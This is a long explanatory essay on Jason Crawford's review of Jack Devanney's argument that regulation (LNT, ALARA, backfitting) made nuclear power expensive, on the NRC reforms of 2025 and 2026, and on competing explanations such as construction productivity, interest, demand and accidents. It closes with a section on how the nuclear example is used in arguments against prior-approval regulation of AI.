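# Jason Crawford's "Why has nuclear power been a flop?" and the warning against regulating AI like nuclear power

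## Crawford's review and the case against radiation rules

Nuclear power plants generate electricity from the heat of splitting uranium atoms. They supply about a tenth of the world's electricity and emit almost no carbon dioxide, but governments and engineers in the 1950s and 1960s expected far more of them. People have long argued about why the technology fell short, and some have applied one explanation well beyond energy policy. Jason Crawford (2021), who writes on the history of technology and founded The Roots of Progress, presented that explanation in April 2021 in *Why has nuclear power been a flop?*, a review of a book by the engineer Jack Devanney with nearly the same title.

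Devanney holds that reactors could be both safe and cheap, and that regulators made them expensive out of an exaggerated fear of small doses of radiation. He has a commercial interest in looser regulation, because his company, ThorCon, wants to build a thorium-fueled molten salt reactor in Indonesia. Most of the review relays Devanney's claims, as Crawford warns, "whether or not I fully agree with them", and Crawford saves his own opinion for the end. The regulator at issue is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that has licensed and inspected civilian nuclear plants since 1975.

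### How cheap plants became expensive

The argument begins with construction costs. Devanney estimates that a plant built for $2.50 per watt of capacity could sell electricity at 3.5 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, below coal at 5 cents and natural gas at 7 to 8. American plants cost two to three times as much to build. Crawford calls himself "a little fuzzy" on how the cost of a plant translates into the price of its power, so a rough calculation may help. At $2.50 per watt, a kilowatt of capacity costs $2,500. If the owner must pay lenders and shareholders 7% of that each year, that comes to $175. Running 90% of the time, that kilowatt produces about 7,900 kilowatt-hours a year, so construction adds 2.2 cents to the cost of each. Fuel and operation add another 1.5 cents, for a total of 3.7 cents. If construction cost three times as much, the total would be more than 8 cents.

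(Analysts usually compare plants by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if built at once, leaving out interest during construction. Two plants can have the same overnight cost and very different final bills if one takes five years and the other twelve.)

Through the 1950s and 1960s, nuclear plants got cheaper along a learning curve, meaning that unit costs fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubled. Crawford says the typical drop is 10 to 25%; at 20%, three doublings cut the cost roughly in half. Around 1970, American costs began to rise and kept rising, but South Korea could still build plants for about $2.50 per watt in 2013. Devanney concludes that American rules make reactors expensive and that nothing in the physics does. The Korean figure supports the claim about physics better than the claim about rules, because the two countries differ in more than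 their regulators.

### Small doses and the linear model

The unit of radiation dose is the sievert, weighted for biological harm; a millisievert is a thousandth of it. Rock, cosmic rays and other natural sources give the average American about 3 millisieverts a year. NRC rules allow a plant to expose a worker to 50 millisieverts a year and a member of the public to 1. Several sieverts at once can kill within weeks. At the far lower doses that concern plant designers, the worry is cancer years later, and here regulators rely on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to total radiation dose, with no safe dose:

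*added risk of fatal cancer = k × dose*, with *k* at about 5% per sievert.

Suppose each of a million people receives 1 millisievert. Each person's added risk is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, so LNT predicts 50 deaths. It also predicts 50 deaths if a thousand people receive 1 sievert each, because only the total dose matters. A model with a threshold above 1 millisievert predicts no deaths among the million. Devanney prefers an S-shaped curve that he calls Sigmoid No Threshold, on which every dose carries some risk but small doses carry far less than under LNT. Crawford puts the difference at "orders of magnitude". If the difference is a factor of 100, the expected number of deaths among the million is 0.5.

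We couldn't tell which of these predictions is right by counting deaths. In its July 2026 proposal to rewrite its radiation rules, the NRC notes that about 20% of Americans can expect to die of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood). That makes 200,000 of the million, and chance alone would move the number by some 400 either way, so fifty more deaths would be undetectable. Both sides therefore have to rely on evidence from biology and from people who have had larger doses.

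Devanney argues that cells repair broken DNA, usually within hours, but make many more mistakes when breaks come too fast. A dose spread over years should therefore do much less harm than the same dose received in a minute. Radiotherapists rely on a similar effect when they split a treatment over many days. Devanney also cites evidence from workers under modern safety standards, populations in places with high natural radiation, an MIT experiment on mice, and Albert Stevens, whom doctors injected with plutonium after misdiagnosing him with terminal stomach cancer. Stevens accumulated 64 sieverts over more than twenty years, ten times the dose that would have killed him if received all at once, and died of heart failure at 79. One case cannot establish a rate, but if the risk were 5% per sievert, he was very lucky not to die of cancer. Crawford cautions that these are Devanney's interpretations,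 and that the researchers themselves did not always draw the same conclusions from their data.

Better evidence has appeared since, and much of it goes against Devanney. INWORKS is a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, whose employers recorded their doses. David Richardson and colleagues published its latest results on solid cancers in the *BMJ* in 2023, after an average follow-up of about 35 years and some 28,000 deaths from those cancers. The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 27 to 77%. (For gamma rays, which account for most of these workers' exposure, a gray equals a sievert.) Applying that increase crudely to a 20% lifetime risk gives about 10 percentage points per sievert, with a range from 5 to 15, so the slope is if anything steeper than the standard 5%. Among workers with less than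 100 milligrays, the estimate roughly doubled but became less certain. The workers received their doses slowly, over whole careers, and Devanney expects repair to keep up with doses received that way. The researchers lacked direct data on smoking, but leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly.

The US Million Person Study, which pools American radiation workers and veterans, supports his case more. Among about 135,000 nuclear plant workers, John Boice and colleagues found that leukemia rose with dose but saw no clear rise in solid cancers as a group. Their study had fewer than half as many workers as INWORKS, so it cannot rule out a modest rise in solid cancers with dose. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that a threshold, if there is one, is no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

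In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, the safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf defended both LNT and its companion rule. They stress that critics have offered no tested replacement. They also observe that the critics quote selectively, since some published research puts the risk of low doses well above the consensus estimate. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation and the International Commission on Radiological Protection both keep the linear model. Both have considered DNA repair, and the 5% figure already includes a twofold reduction for low and slow doses. At tens of millisieverts the evidence now favors something close to LNT. At 1 millisievert nobody knows whether the model holds, so applying it there is a policy choice.

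### ALARA and the price of electricity

If every dose does some harm, staying under the legal limit is not enough. This is the reasoning behind ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", the rule that radiation exposure be cut below the legal limits as far as is reasonable. Devanney claims that regulators treat any safety cost as reasonable so long as nuclear power stays about as expensive as its competitors. If coal power sells for 5 cents and an engineer finds a way to make nuclear power for 4, the regulator can demand new protections until nuclear power costs 5 cents too. Crawford concludes that innovation cannot make nuclear power cheaper than its competitors, because regulators use each saving to justify a stricter requirement.

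The wording of the rule does not support this. The NRC's definition requires "every reasonable effort" to hold doses below the limits, taking account of the state of technology and of what an improvement costs relative to its benefit for health and safety. The price of coal is not a factor. The NRC also sets a dollar value for avoided radiation doses in a document called NUREG-1530. Since 2022, that value has been $5,200 per person-rem, which is a dose of 10 millisieverts to one person. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, 2,000 person-rem correspond to one death, so the agency values preventing a death at about $10 million. If a shield costs $1 million and would spare workers 100 person-rem over its life, its benefit is $520,000, and it fails the cost-benefit test whether the plant's electricity sells for 3 or 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

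Practice has been looser than that, as the NRC now concedes. Its 2026 proposal says that the test of reasonableness has "gradually become an expectation" that plants will use any available means of reducing dose. Companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and their benchmarks are generally well above the NUREG-1530 figure. This supports Devanney, though the timing of the NRC's concession weakens it as evidence. In 2021, when the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon LNT, it described ALARA as a matter of taking reasonable measures and dismissed complaints about cost. Its emphasis changed after the president had ordered it to reconsider. Paying too much for each unit of dose avoided is also different from pushing the price of nuclear power up to that of its rivals, because it can waste a good deal of money without making cheap nuclear power impossible.

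ALARA also covers less than the review implies. Crawford's examples of the waste it caused include a ban on multiplexing, or sending many signals down one wire. A plant that needed 670,000 yards of cable in 1973 needed 1,267,000 by 1978. He also cites a 1972 decision to make designers plan for a main coolant pipe breaking clean through in an instant. Devanney considers such a break physically impossible for steel, and planning for it led to heavy restraints and larger emergency cooling systems. Both requirements concern accidents, whereas ALARA governs the doses people receive in normal operation. Guerra and Khlaaf make the same distinction and complain that critics blame ALARA for costs and delays that have many other sources. Devanney connects the two by arguing that people who fear tiny doses will treat any conceivable leak as a catastrophe and demand protection at any price. That may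 be so, but rewriting ALARA would not do much to reduce public fear.

### Backfitting and the regulator's incentives

Rules do the most harm when they change partway through a project. Backfitting means applying new safety requirements to plants already approved, under construction or running. According to Devanney, it became routine in the 1970s. Oil prices tripled between 1969 and 1973, utilities rushed to build, and companies in a hurry agreed to whatever regulators asked. Coal also grew more expensive during the boom, but wages and fuel prices could fall again afterward, while most of the regulation stayed in place. This tendency to add rules after problems and seldom remove them is called a regulatory ratchet.

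His example is the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. Construction began in 1968, and the plant was due to be finished in 1973 for $300 million. In 1974 government auditors documented 23 changes that required workers to tear out and rebuild a structure or component, or add a new one. The plant opened in 1981 and cost $1,700 million. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1973 and 1981, so the real increase was nearer threefold than sixfold, which is still a very large overrun for a buyer. It is less clear how much of the increase came from the 23 changes, because Crawford doesn't say what they cost, and an eight-year delay at 1970s interest rates would have been expensive whatever the cause.

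The NRC later limited backfitting. Under a rule it adopted in 1985 and reissued in 1988, after a court struck down the first version, the agency must show that a backfit would substantially increase safety and that the gain justifies the cost. Changes it considers necessary for adequate protection, or for compliance with existing rules, are exempt. The rule came too late for Sequoyah and other plants of its generation, but it means that the backfitting of the 1970s is a poor description of American law since then.

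Crawford says the NRC's staff like nuclear power, and he attributes this behavior to the agency's incentives. The NRC takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for new plants, so delay is always the safer choice. It also bills applicants close to $300 for each hour of review, which he thinks rewards it for being slow. An approval takes several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

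The point about blame is persuasive and applies to many agencies that approve things. The point about billing is weaker, because Congress sets the NRC's budget and requires the agency to recover most of it in fees. An extra hour billed to one applicant mainly reduces what the agency must collect from everyone else. Devanney would instead fund the NRC through a tax on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, to give it a stake in the industry's growth. But Congress created the NRC to end that kind of stake. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated reactors, and had lost public trust in doing so. In 2024 Congress tried a milder remedy in the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit nuclear power.

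Devanney also criticizes the industry, which told the public that core damage would occur less than once in a million reactor-years. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened in under 15,000. He expects one accident per 3,000 reactor-years, which fits the record if Fukushima's three melted reactors are counted separately, and thinks companies should say so openly, as airlines do about crashes. He also accuses established firms of living comfortably off cleanup contracts and of checking paperwork instead of welds.

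Devanney also wants engineers to build and test reactors before anyone licenses them. American law subjects even test reactors to prior approval, which means a product may not be built or released until a regulator has reviewed and accepted it. The company NuScale, for example, had to argue from computer models that boron in its cooling water would not collect in the wrong place during an emergency, a question that a prototype could have answered. He proposes a federal test site where inspectors could shut down an unsafe reactor but would not have to approve it first.

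### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The US government has since taken up parts of this program. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA, which, in words quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". He asked it to consider fixed limits instead, much as Devanney had proposed. AIP notes that Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, had also called for an end to ALARA. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, dropped ALARA in January 2026, before the NRC acted, and did not adopt a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

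The NRC published its own proposal on July 15, 2026. If it becomes final, it will be the largest revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026). The NRC would delete ALARA from its regulations, which is half of what Devanney wanted, but it found no accepted alternative to the linear model and no scientific basis for a dose below which cancer risk is zero. It would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", under which a plant must take stricter precautions as doses pass set levels below the limit.

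The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the standards for exposure "are not changing", according to McDermott's (2026) Associated Press report, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. The headline limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let some workers exceed the annual limit if they stay within a multiyear one, and let plants apply for higher public limits case by case. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the NRC has confirmed the science behind LNT while discarding the principle based on it. Guerra and Khlaaf had warned in 2025 that the White House was steering an agency that Congress meant to be independent.

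The expected saving is the number in the proposal that matters most for Devanney's argument. The NRC estimates that the whole industry, including hospitals and other users of radioactive material, would save $9.53 million a year. American reactors produce roughly 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even if all of the saving went to them, it would be about a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and designers of new reactors may gain more than owners of old ones, who have already paid for their shielding. Still, the gap that Devanney wants to explain is several cents per kilowatt-hour. If radiation rules account for much of that gap, either the reform would keep the requirements responsible for most of their cost, or it would bring large savings that the NRC could not quantify. The proposal does affect accident planning.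 The NRC would judge the doses that designers calculate for accidents against a single figure of 10 rem (100 millisieverts), and retire the vaguer standards "well within" and "small fraction of".

Nieh (2026) refused Senator Patty Murray's request for more time, and public comment closed on August 31. Trump's order set a deadline of November 23, 2026 for the NRC's final rules, and in March officials said they would meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The details given here come from the July proposal and may change in the final rules.

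The NRC has also moved closer to the testing before licensing that Devanney wants. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* that on October 22 the agency finalized a rule letting applicants for commercial licenses rely on data from demonstration reactors authorized by the Energy Department or the Department of War. The rule stops short of allowing a test site with no advance approval, but it would have helped NuScale somewhat.

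### Crawford's reservations

Crawford's verdict on the book is more tentative than his summary of it. He writes that he was early in his research and did not yet know enough to evaluate the book fully, but he found its arguments "compelling". He liked that Devanney puts numbers on his claims and blames systems and incentives rather than stupid or wicked people. He wanted a clearer model of costs, showing how much of the price of nuclear electricity comes from construction, how much comes from fuel and operation, and how far it depends on interest rates and building times. He noticed that the book leaves out the spread of nuclear weapons and the utilities that buy the plants. Many of these utilities are monopolies, and he believed that the law guarantees them a profit margin, so they may have had little reason to fight rising costs. He said he would like to hear thoughtful counterarguments.

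## Other explanations of nuclear power's decline

Crawford wanted a clearer account of what makes up the cost of a nuclear plant. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) had provided part of one five months before his review, in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, which broke down American costs item by item. They found that safety rules were one of several causes of the increase. Other writers blame interest rates, weak demand, cheap gas or public opposition. These explanations are hard to weigh separately against Devanney's because most of the causes made the others worse.

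### Construction sites and one-off designs

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that overnight costs across 107 American plants rose by about 115% each time the total built doubled. On a learning curve, they should have fallen. An average could hide a design that was getting cheaper, so the researchers also looked separately at the four standard reactor designs that American utilities built in large numbers. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

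To find out why, they used a Department of Energy database that priced a plant with one standard Westinghouse reactor under 61 headings. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervisors and temporary buildings, although the reactor stayed the same. The database's compilers blamed many new safety rules, constant redesign, work done twice and low morale. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) quotes them as tracing most of the increase to "accountability type requirements", which include regulatory reviews, inspections and repeated checks of the design. This is some of the best evidence for Devanney's view, but the data start in 1976, and costs had been rising since about 1970.

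The researchers put a number on safety rules only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Their model is simple. For each material,

*cost = volume × (price + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour)*.

"Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach ..." uses design drawings and site records to estimate how much each variable added to the cost of a reactor's containment building, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. It attributes about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work, and another 30% to research and development, mainly a new design with a much thicker steel shell. It attributes the remaining 40% or so to a decline in site work that no regulation had directly required.

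These shares rest on the researchers' judgment about causes, which they checked against patents, papers and surveys of workers. The new design was partly meant to improve safety, so safety's full share may be higher than 30%. The direct cost of the containment is only 3 or 4% of a plant's cost, and nobody knows whether the same split holds for the rest.

The fall in productivity is easier to measure. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of concrete a nuclear crew placed per hour fell by half, and the amount of steel fell by 40%. Productivity declined five or six times as fast as in American construction generally. Craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, got in each other's way or had clashing schedules. Inspections and late design changes can leave a crew idle, but so can a manager's failure to order materials.

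Building the same plant a second time is easier because the engineers have already corrected the drawings, the suppliers have their tooling and the welders know the awkward joints. American utilities mostly hired their own designers and builders, so two plants with the same reactor could differ in almost everything around it. Forsyth and colleagues cite an older analysis by Charles Komanoff, who found that costs fell by 7% each time an engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had designed. Rising costs elsewhere easily outweighed this modest saving.

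Britain offers a clearer case. In *Why British nuclear flopped*, published in Works in Progress, Alex Chalmers describes how rival groups of companies built five stations of a new gas-cooled type from 1965, each struggling separately with the same boilers. By 1974 none was running and costs had risen by an average of 50%. The first, Dungeness B, started up 13 years late at four times its budget. Britain merged the rival builders into one company in 1973, and the last two stations, ordered in 1978, shared a design. Both took eight years, and one, Heysham 2, came within 5% of its original estimate.

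British inspectors ordered redesigns at Dungeness, but much of the trouble came from a weak contractor, a boiler that didn't fit and bad welding. The trouble also began before 1974, when Britain adopted its own version of ALARA. A nuclear program can evidently go badly wrong under fairly light regulation. Rule changes can still make standardization impossible, because a requirement introduced between one plant and the next makes the second a new design.

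### How delay and interest multiply

Overnight cost leaves out interest, and for a slow project interest can be the largest item. Suppose a utility spends evenly over *T* years and pays interest at a rate *r*, compounded continuously. The final bill is then

*overnight cost × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)*.

At 10%, a 5-year build ends at about 1.30 times its overnight cost and a 13-year build at 2.05 times, with no change in the design. (Sequoyah was supposed to take 5 years and took 13.) Halving the interest rate gives two more cases to compare:

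| Interest rate | 5-year build | 13-year build |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 2.05 |

For a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion, going from a quick build at 5% interest to a slow one at 10% adds $910 million. The higher rate alone would have added $160 million, and the delay alone $270 million. The remaining $480 million, more than half, arises only when the delay and the higher rate occur together. Someone who blames regulators for the delay can attribute that $480 million to regulation, but it can equally be attributed to the rise in interest rates. There is no single correct way to divide the added cost between the two causes, because removing either one would have avoided the $480 million.

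Regulators delayed some plants, but so did late equipment, botched work and utilities that no longer needed the power. Slow construction also raises the overnight cost itself, because supervisors must be paid and cranes hired for longer.

American utilities faced conditions close to the worst case in this table. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. Those shares imply total costs of roughly 1.5 and 2.9 times overnight cost. Part of the high interest rates of those years only made up for inflation, so the real burden grew less than these figures suggest.

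### Demand and cheap gas

For two decades before 1973, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double every ten years. Growth then fell to between 2 and 3%, at which demand rises by less than a third in a decade. Utilities had ordered reactors to meet demand that did not materialize. Weak demand also makes it harder for nuclear power to compete with coal, because once demand stops growing, a new nuclear plant has to be cheaper than the fuel for existing coal plants, not just cheaper than a new coal plant.

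*Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that technology enthusiasts neglect this side of the story. In the revival that began in the 2000s, the NRC licensed fourteen large reactors, and utilities completed only two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. The fourteen were two each at Vogtle, VC Summer, South Texas, Levy, Lee and Turkey Point, and one each at Fermi and North Anna. The owners of VC Summer in South Carolina also started construction but abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

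The NRC licensed all fourteen, so the other twelve did not fail for lack of a license, though the NRC's requirements may have made them more expensive. Gas had meanwhile become much cheaper. A reply to the post cites a 2015 paper by Hausman and colleagues, who found that gas prices were more than 45% lower than they would have been without the shale boom. The post gives more weight to the 2008 financial crisis, after which American electricity generation stopped growing.

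The author's other example is France, whose reactors ran at an average of 61% of full capacity in 1988, so it had little reason to build more. National output is fairly consistent with this, since roughly 260 billion kilowatt-hours from a little over 50 gigawatts of reactors comes to just under 60%. The figure somewhat exaggerates the surplus, because France got about 70% of its electricity from reactors and had to turn some of them down at night and in summer. But France had no independent nuclear regulator until 2006, as Chalmers notes, so an agency like the NRC cannot have ended its building program.

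In Britain, gas-fired capacity grew from 1 gigawatt in 1990 to 23 gigawatts in 2000. Electricity prices collapsed after a market reform in 2001, and the following year the private owner of most British reactors needed a £410 million emergency loan from the government.

Weak demand and cheap gas explain cancelled orders much better than they explain rising costs. Weak demand may lead a utility to delay a half-built plant, but it doesn't make crews pour concrete more slowly. Devanney could reply that reactors selling power at under 4 cents per kilowatt-hour would have found buyers even in a flat market. That might have been true when the competition was coal plants in the 1980s, but it is much less certain for American gas plants after 2008, whose power often cost well below the 7 to 8 cents he assumes.

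### Opposition and accidents

Local opposition could stop even a finished plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete by the mid-1980s but never entered commercial service. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required plans for evacuating the area around a plant, and the county refused to take part in Shoreham's. Politics and regulation are hard to separate in this case, because a federal safety rule gave local opponents their leverage.

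Ted Nordhaus, founder of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, considers the Three Mile Island accident central to nuclear power's decline in the United States. He writes in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that about a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, and that delays and costs at those plants soared afterward. The productivity figures support him, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980.

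But the industry's problems began before the accident. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, compared seven countries and found that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, report that about 40% of all American cancellations also came before the accident. They accept that the accident raised costs through new rules and longer building times, but they think the industry was already in serious difficulty. The dates also fit Devanney's account, because he says backfitting became routine in the early 1970s.

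Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 came too late to explain the American decline, though they mattered elsewhere. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany has closed all of its reactors since Fukushima. In the United States, the financial crisis had already weakened the case for new plants when Fukushima made it politically harder for the Obama administration to expand its support for them.

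A more basic objection to Devanney is that light-water reactors, the type in most nuclear plants, cannot be run safely without high costs. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* argues this, noting that these reactors need cooling even after they shut down. The article blames the industry's early experts for committing to a demanding design and then dismissing the public's doubts. It points out that the Diablo Canyon plant in California needs over seven times as many workers and consultants as a fossil-fuel plant of similar output. If this is right, nuclear power may not be able to be both cheap and safe, at least with present designs. The obvious way to test this is to look at the countries that build cheaply.

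### What other countries paid

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some places and periods. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

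Lovering and her coauthors had criticized two earlier papers by Koomey and colleagues, who replied sharply. They argued that most of the cost declines came from small demonstration plants and early commercial ones, which are a poor guide to large modern reactors. In the modern era, they said, only South Korea showed falling costs, and its figures came from the state-owned nuclear utility, with no independent audit. They also objected that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and that overnight costs exclude interest.

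The criticism of the Korean data is serious. The point about interest, though, could also strengthen Devanney's case, because if regulators cause delay, overnight costs leave out part of the harm they do. The two sides agree on more than the tone of the reply suggests. Both think that reactor costs depend heavily on each country's institutions, not on physics alone. Neither paper shows how much of the difference in costs comes from regulators.

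More recent figures still favor South Korea. Asia Business Daily gives South Korea's construction cost in 2021 as $3,571 per kilowatt, less than half the French figure of $7,931. At about $3.60 per watt, this is well above the 2013 figure of $2.50 that Crawford used. Schedules have also slipped. Construction of Saeul 3 began in 2017, but the reactor did not start its first chain reaction until April 2026, and two shutdowns have interrupted its tests since, according to the World Nuclear Association's *South Korea*. At a joint workshop in November 2025, American and Korean professionals named the same causes of overruns in both countries. EIRP (2026), an American energy policy group that helped organize the workshop, lists unfinished designs, poor project management and shortages of skilled workers and parts.

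Korea's safety record is too short to show whether its reactors are cheap because they are less safe. Its plants have run for roughly 700 reactor-years. At Devanney's rate of one accident per 3,000 reactor-years, Korea would have had about an 80% chance of having no accidents in that time. At twice that rate, the chance would still be over 60%.

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly flat afterward. American costs had risen about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. China builds most reactors in five to six years. The researchers give the most credit to Chinese suppliers, who make some components for half the price of imports, but they also credit stable rules, low-interest loans and assured demand. They show that plants with more Chinese parts cost less,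 but China was also gaining experience and standardizing its designs as it replaced imports, so the comparison can't isolate the suppliers' effect. Regulation still changed after Fukushima, when China sped up its adoption of advanced safety features, but costs stayed about level.

In 2025 the British government asked John Fingleton, a former head of its competition authority, to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and regulation "central to this relative decline". It describes overlapping regulators, decisions out of proportion to the risk, and officials who get blamed for failure but no credit for success. Crawford makes much the same criticisms of the NRC. The government has accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and plans to carry them out by the end of 2027,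 according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

Fingleton's job was to examine regulation, so it is unsurprising that he found many problems with it. He did not try to measure its share of costs. He also blames near-monopoly companies with little reason to save money, and a habit of treating every plant as a separate project. He attributes Britain's loss of its early lead in the 1970s to technical problems with reactors, changing politics and North Sea oil and gas. One of his examples shows how hard it can be to assign blame. A company told the taskforce that it had decided against factory-built modules, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because the regulator would not have liked them, but the regulator said that nobody had asked it about them.

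Hinkley Point C, under construction in southwest England, allows a more direct test because France, Finland and China have built the same basic reactor. Chalmers reports that British requirements led to 7,000 design changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. The regulator insisted on an extra analog control system, which the other three countries had not thought necessary and which took 12 years to develop, approve and build. These requirements added a large cost that seems avoidable. But the French plant, Flamanville 3, took 17 years and ended at about four times its original budget without the British changes, and the Finnish plant ran many years late. Chalmers estimates that Hinkley's power will cost six times as much as power from a modern Korean plant. Even if the British requirements had raised every cost at Hinkley by 35%, as they did the amount of steel, they would explain only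 a small part of that gap.

### Regulation's share of the blame

Forsyth and colleagues tried to divide the blame directly by comparing two versions of the same American reactor, taken from the database that Eash-Gates and colleagues used. In 1987, a plant with typical management cost $2.53 billion before interest and took 98 months, while a well-run one cost $1.46 billion and took 72. They then modeled who had caused the difference, and attributed 41% of it to the design and management team, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers.

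Several of the inputs are assumptions. For example, the researchers chose scores for how competent the designers and builders were, and attributed all rework caused by incomplete designs to the regulator, which may be too harsh. A bigger limitation, which favors the regulator, is that both plants answered to the NRC, so the comparison leaves out any costs the agency added to every plant. The 22% is therefore a share of the gap between typical and good projects, and explains little about why even the good ones had become expensive. The size of that gap is still evidence against blaming regulation alone, because the better teams built for 42% less under the same agency.

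Regulation was probably one of the largest causes of rising costs for American plants that were partway through construction in the 1970s and early 1980s, and perhaps the largest if the delay and rework it caused are included. The case for blaming regulation is weaker for Vogtle and Flamanville, where builders started with incomplete designs and had lost much of their earlier skill. It is weaker still for the orders that utilities cancelled because demand had stopped growing. The evidence also counts more heavily against rules that change during construction than against strict rules. None of these studies gives a separate figure for LNT or ALARA, the two doctrines that Devanney blames most. The regulatory costs they identify come mainly from inspections, paperwork and redesign.

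## How the nuclear story is used against AI regulation

Crawford's review of Devanney did not mention AI. He came to the subject two years later, through medical regulation. In May 2023, he compared the NRC with the boards that review medical experiments, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, and concluded that prior approval itself "is broken" (Crawford, 2023). The essay mentions AI only in passing, but it contains most of the argument he would soon make about it.

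### Crawford's case against prior approval

From 1906 the FDA could punish companies for false labels, but it had no say over what they sold. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a relative of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't respond within 60 days, the drug was approved. After thalidomide harmed some 10,000 babies in Europe, a 1962 law gave the agency 180 days and ended approval by default. The law also made companies prove that their drugs worked. This rule had nothing to do with thalidomide; a senator had wanted it for other reasons, and the scandal got it passed.

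Environmental reviews grew longer without any such disaster. Opponents of a project could sue an agency for writing a report with too little detail, and each case the agency lost raised the standard for later reports. Early reports were less than ten typed pages long, while those finished between 2013 and 2017 averaged 586 pages, plus appendices.

By this time Crawford was giving his own view of nuclear power, not just relaying Devanney's. He wrote that the cause of the rising costs was controversial but that, in his opinion, it was mainly the rapid growth of regulation around 1970. He also conceded that ALARA was not the single root of the problem, after the writer Brian Potter pointed out that other countries and the US Navy follow the same rule, some of them more sensibly.

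Crawford had picked cases of overreach, and he also asked where regulation had worked. Building codes, restaurant inspections and driver's licenses seem to have made people safer without crippling what they regulate. All of them require permission in advance, so prior approval can't be the whole problem. It may work tolerably well where the tests are cheap and the standard for passing is clear to everyone. He proposed liability as an alternative. When American law made it easier for injured workers to get compensation from their employers in the early twentieth century, factories invested in safety, and injury rates eventually fell by around 90%.

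In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published the same year by The Roots of Progress, Crawford urged fellow technology enthusiasts to stop treating safety as the enemy. He argued that ordinary software bugs could cause disasters once AI ran power plants, cargo ships and financial markets. But he feared that Congress might create an agency to review every AI system and demand proof of safety, which "could end up like nuclear, where nothing gets approved". He preferred the Department of Transportation's approach to self-driving cars, which companies were testing and introducing step by step.

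In another essay, Crawford (2023) sorts technologies into four levels of safety. The worst pathogens and weapons are at level 1. Level 2 includes power plants and airliners, which are safe in the hands of trained professionals. Cars are at level 3 and household goods at level 4. He adds that how tightly to regulate a technology depends on its value as well as its danger. On this view, nuclear power needed careful operators and inspectors, as aviation did, but regulators erred by ignoring the value of cheap electricity. He doesn't say which level AI belongs to.

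Crawford made his fullest statement on AI policy in June 2024, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange of letters with Clara Collier in Asterisk, the magazine she edits. He opposed new government agencies for AI, especially any that would have to approve systems before release and saw their job as ensuring that systems were "proven safe". He also opposed licenses for AI chips, for the clusters built from them, and for training runs (the long computations that produce a model).

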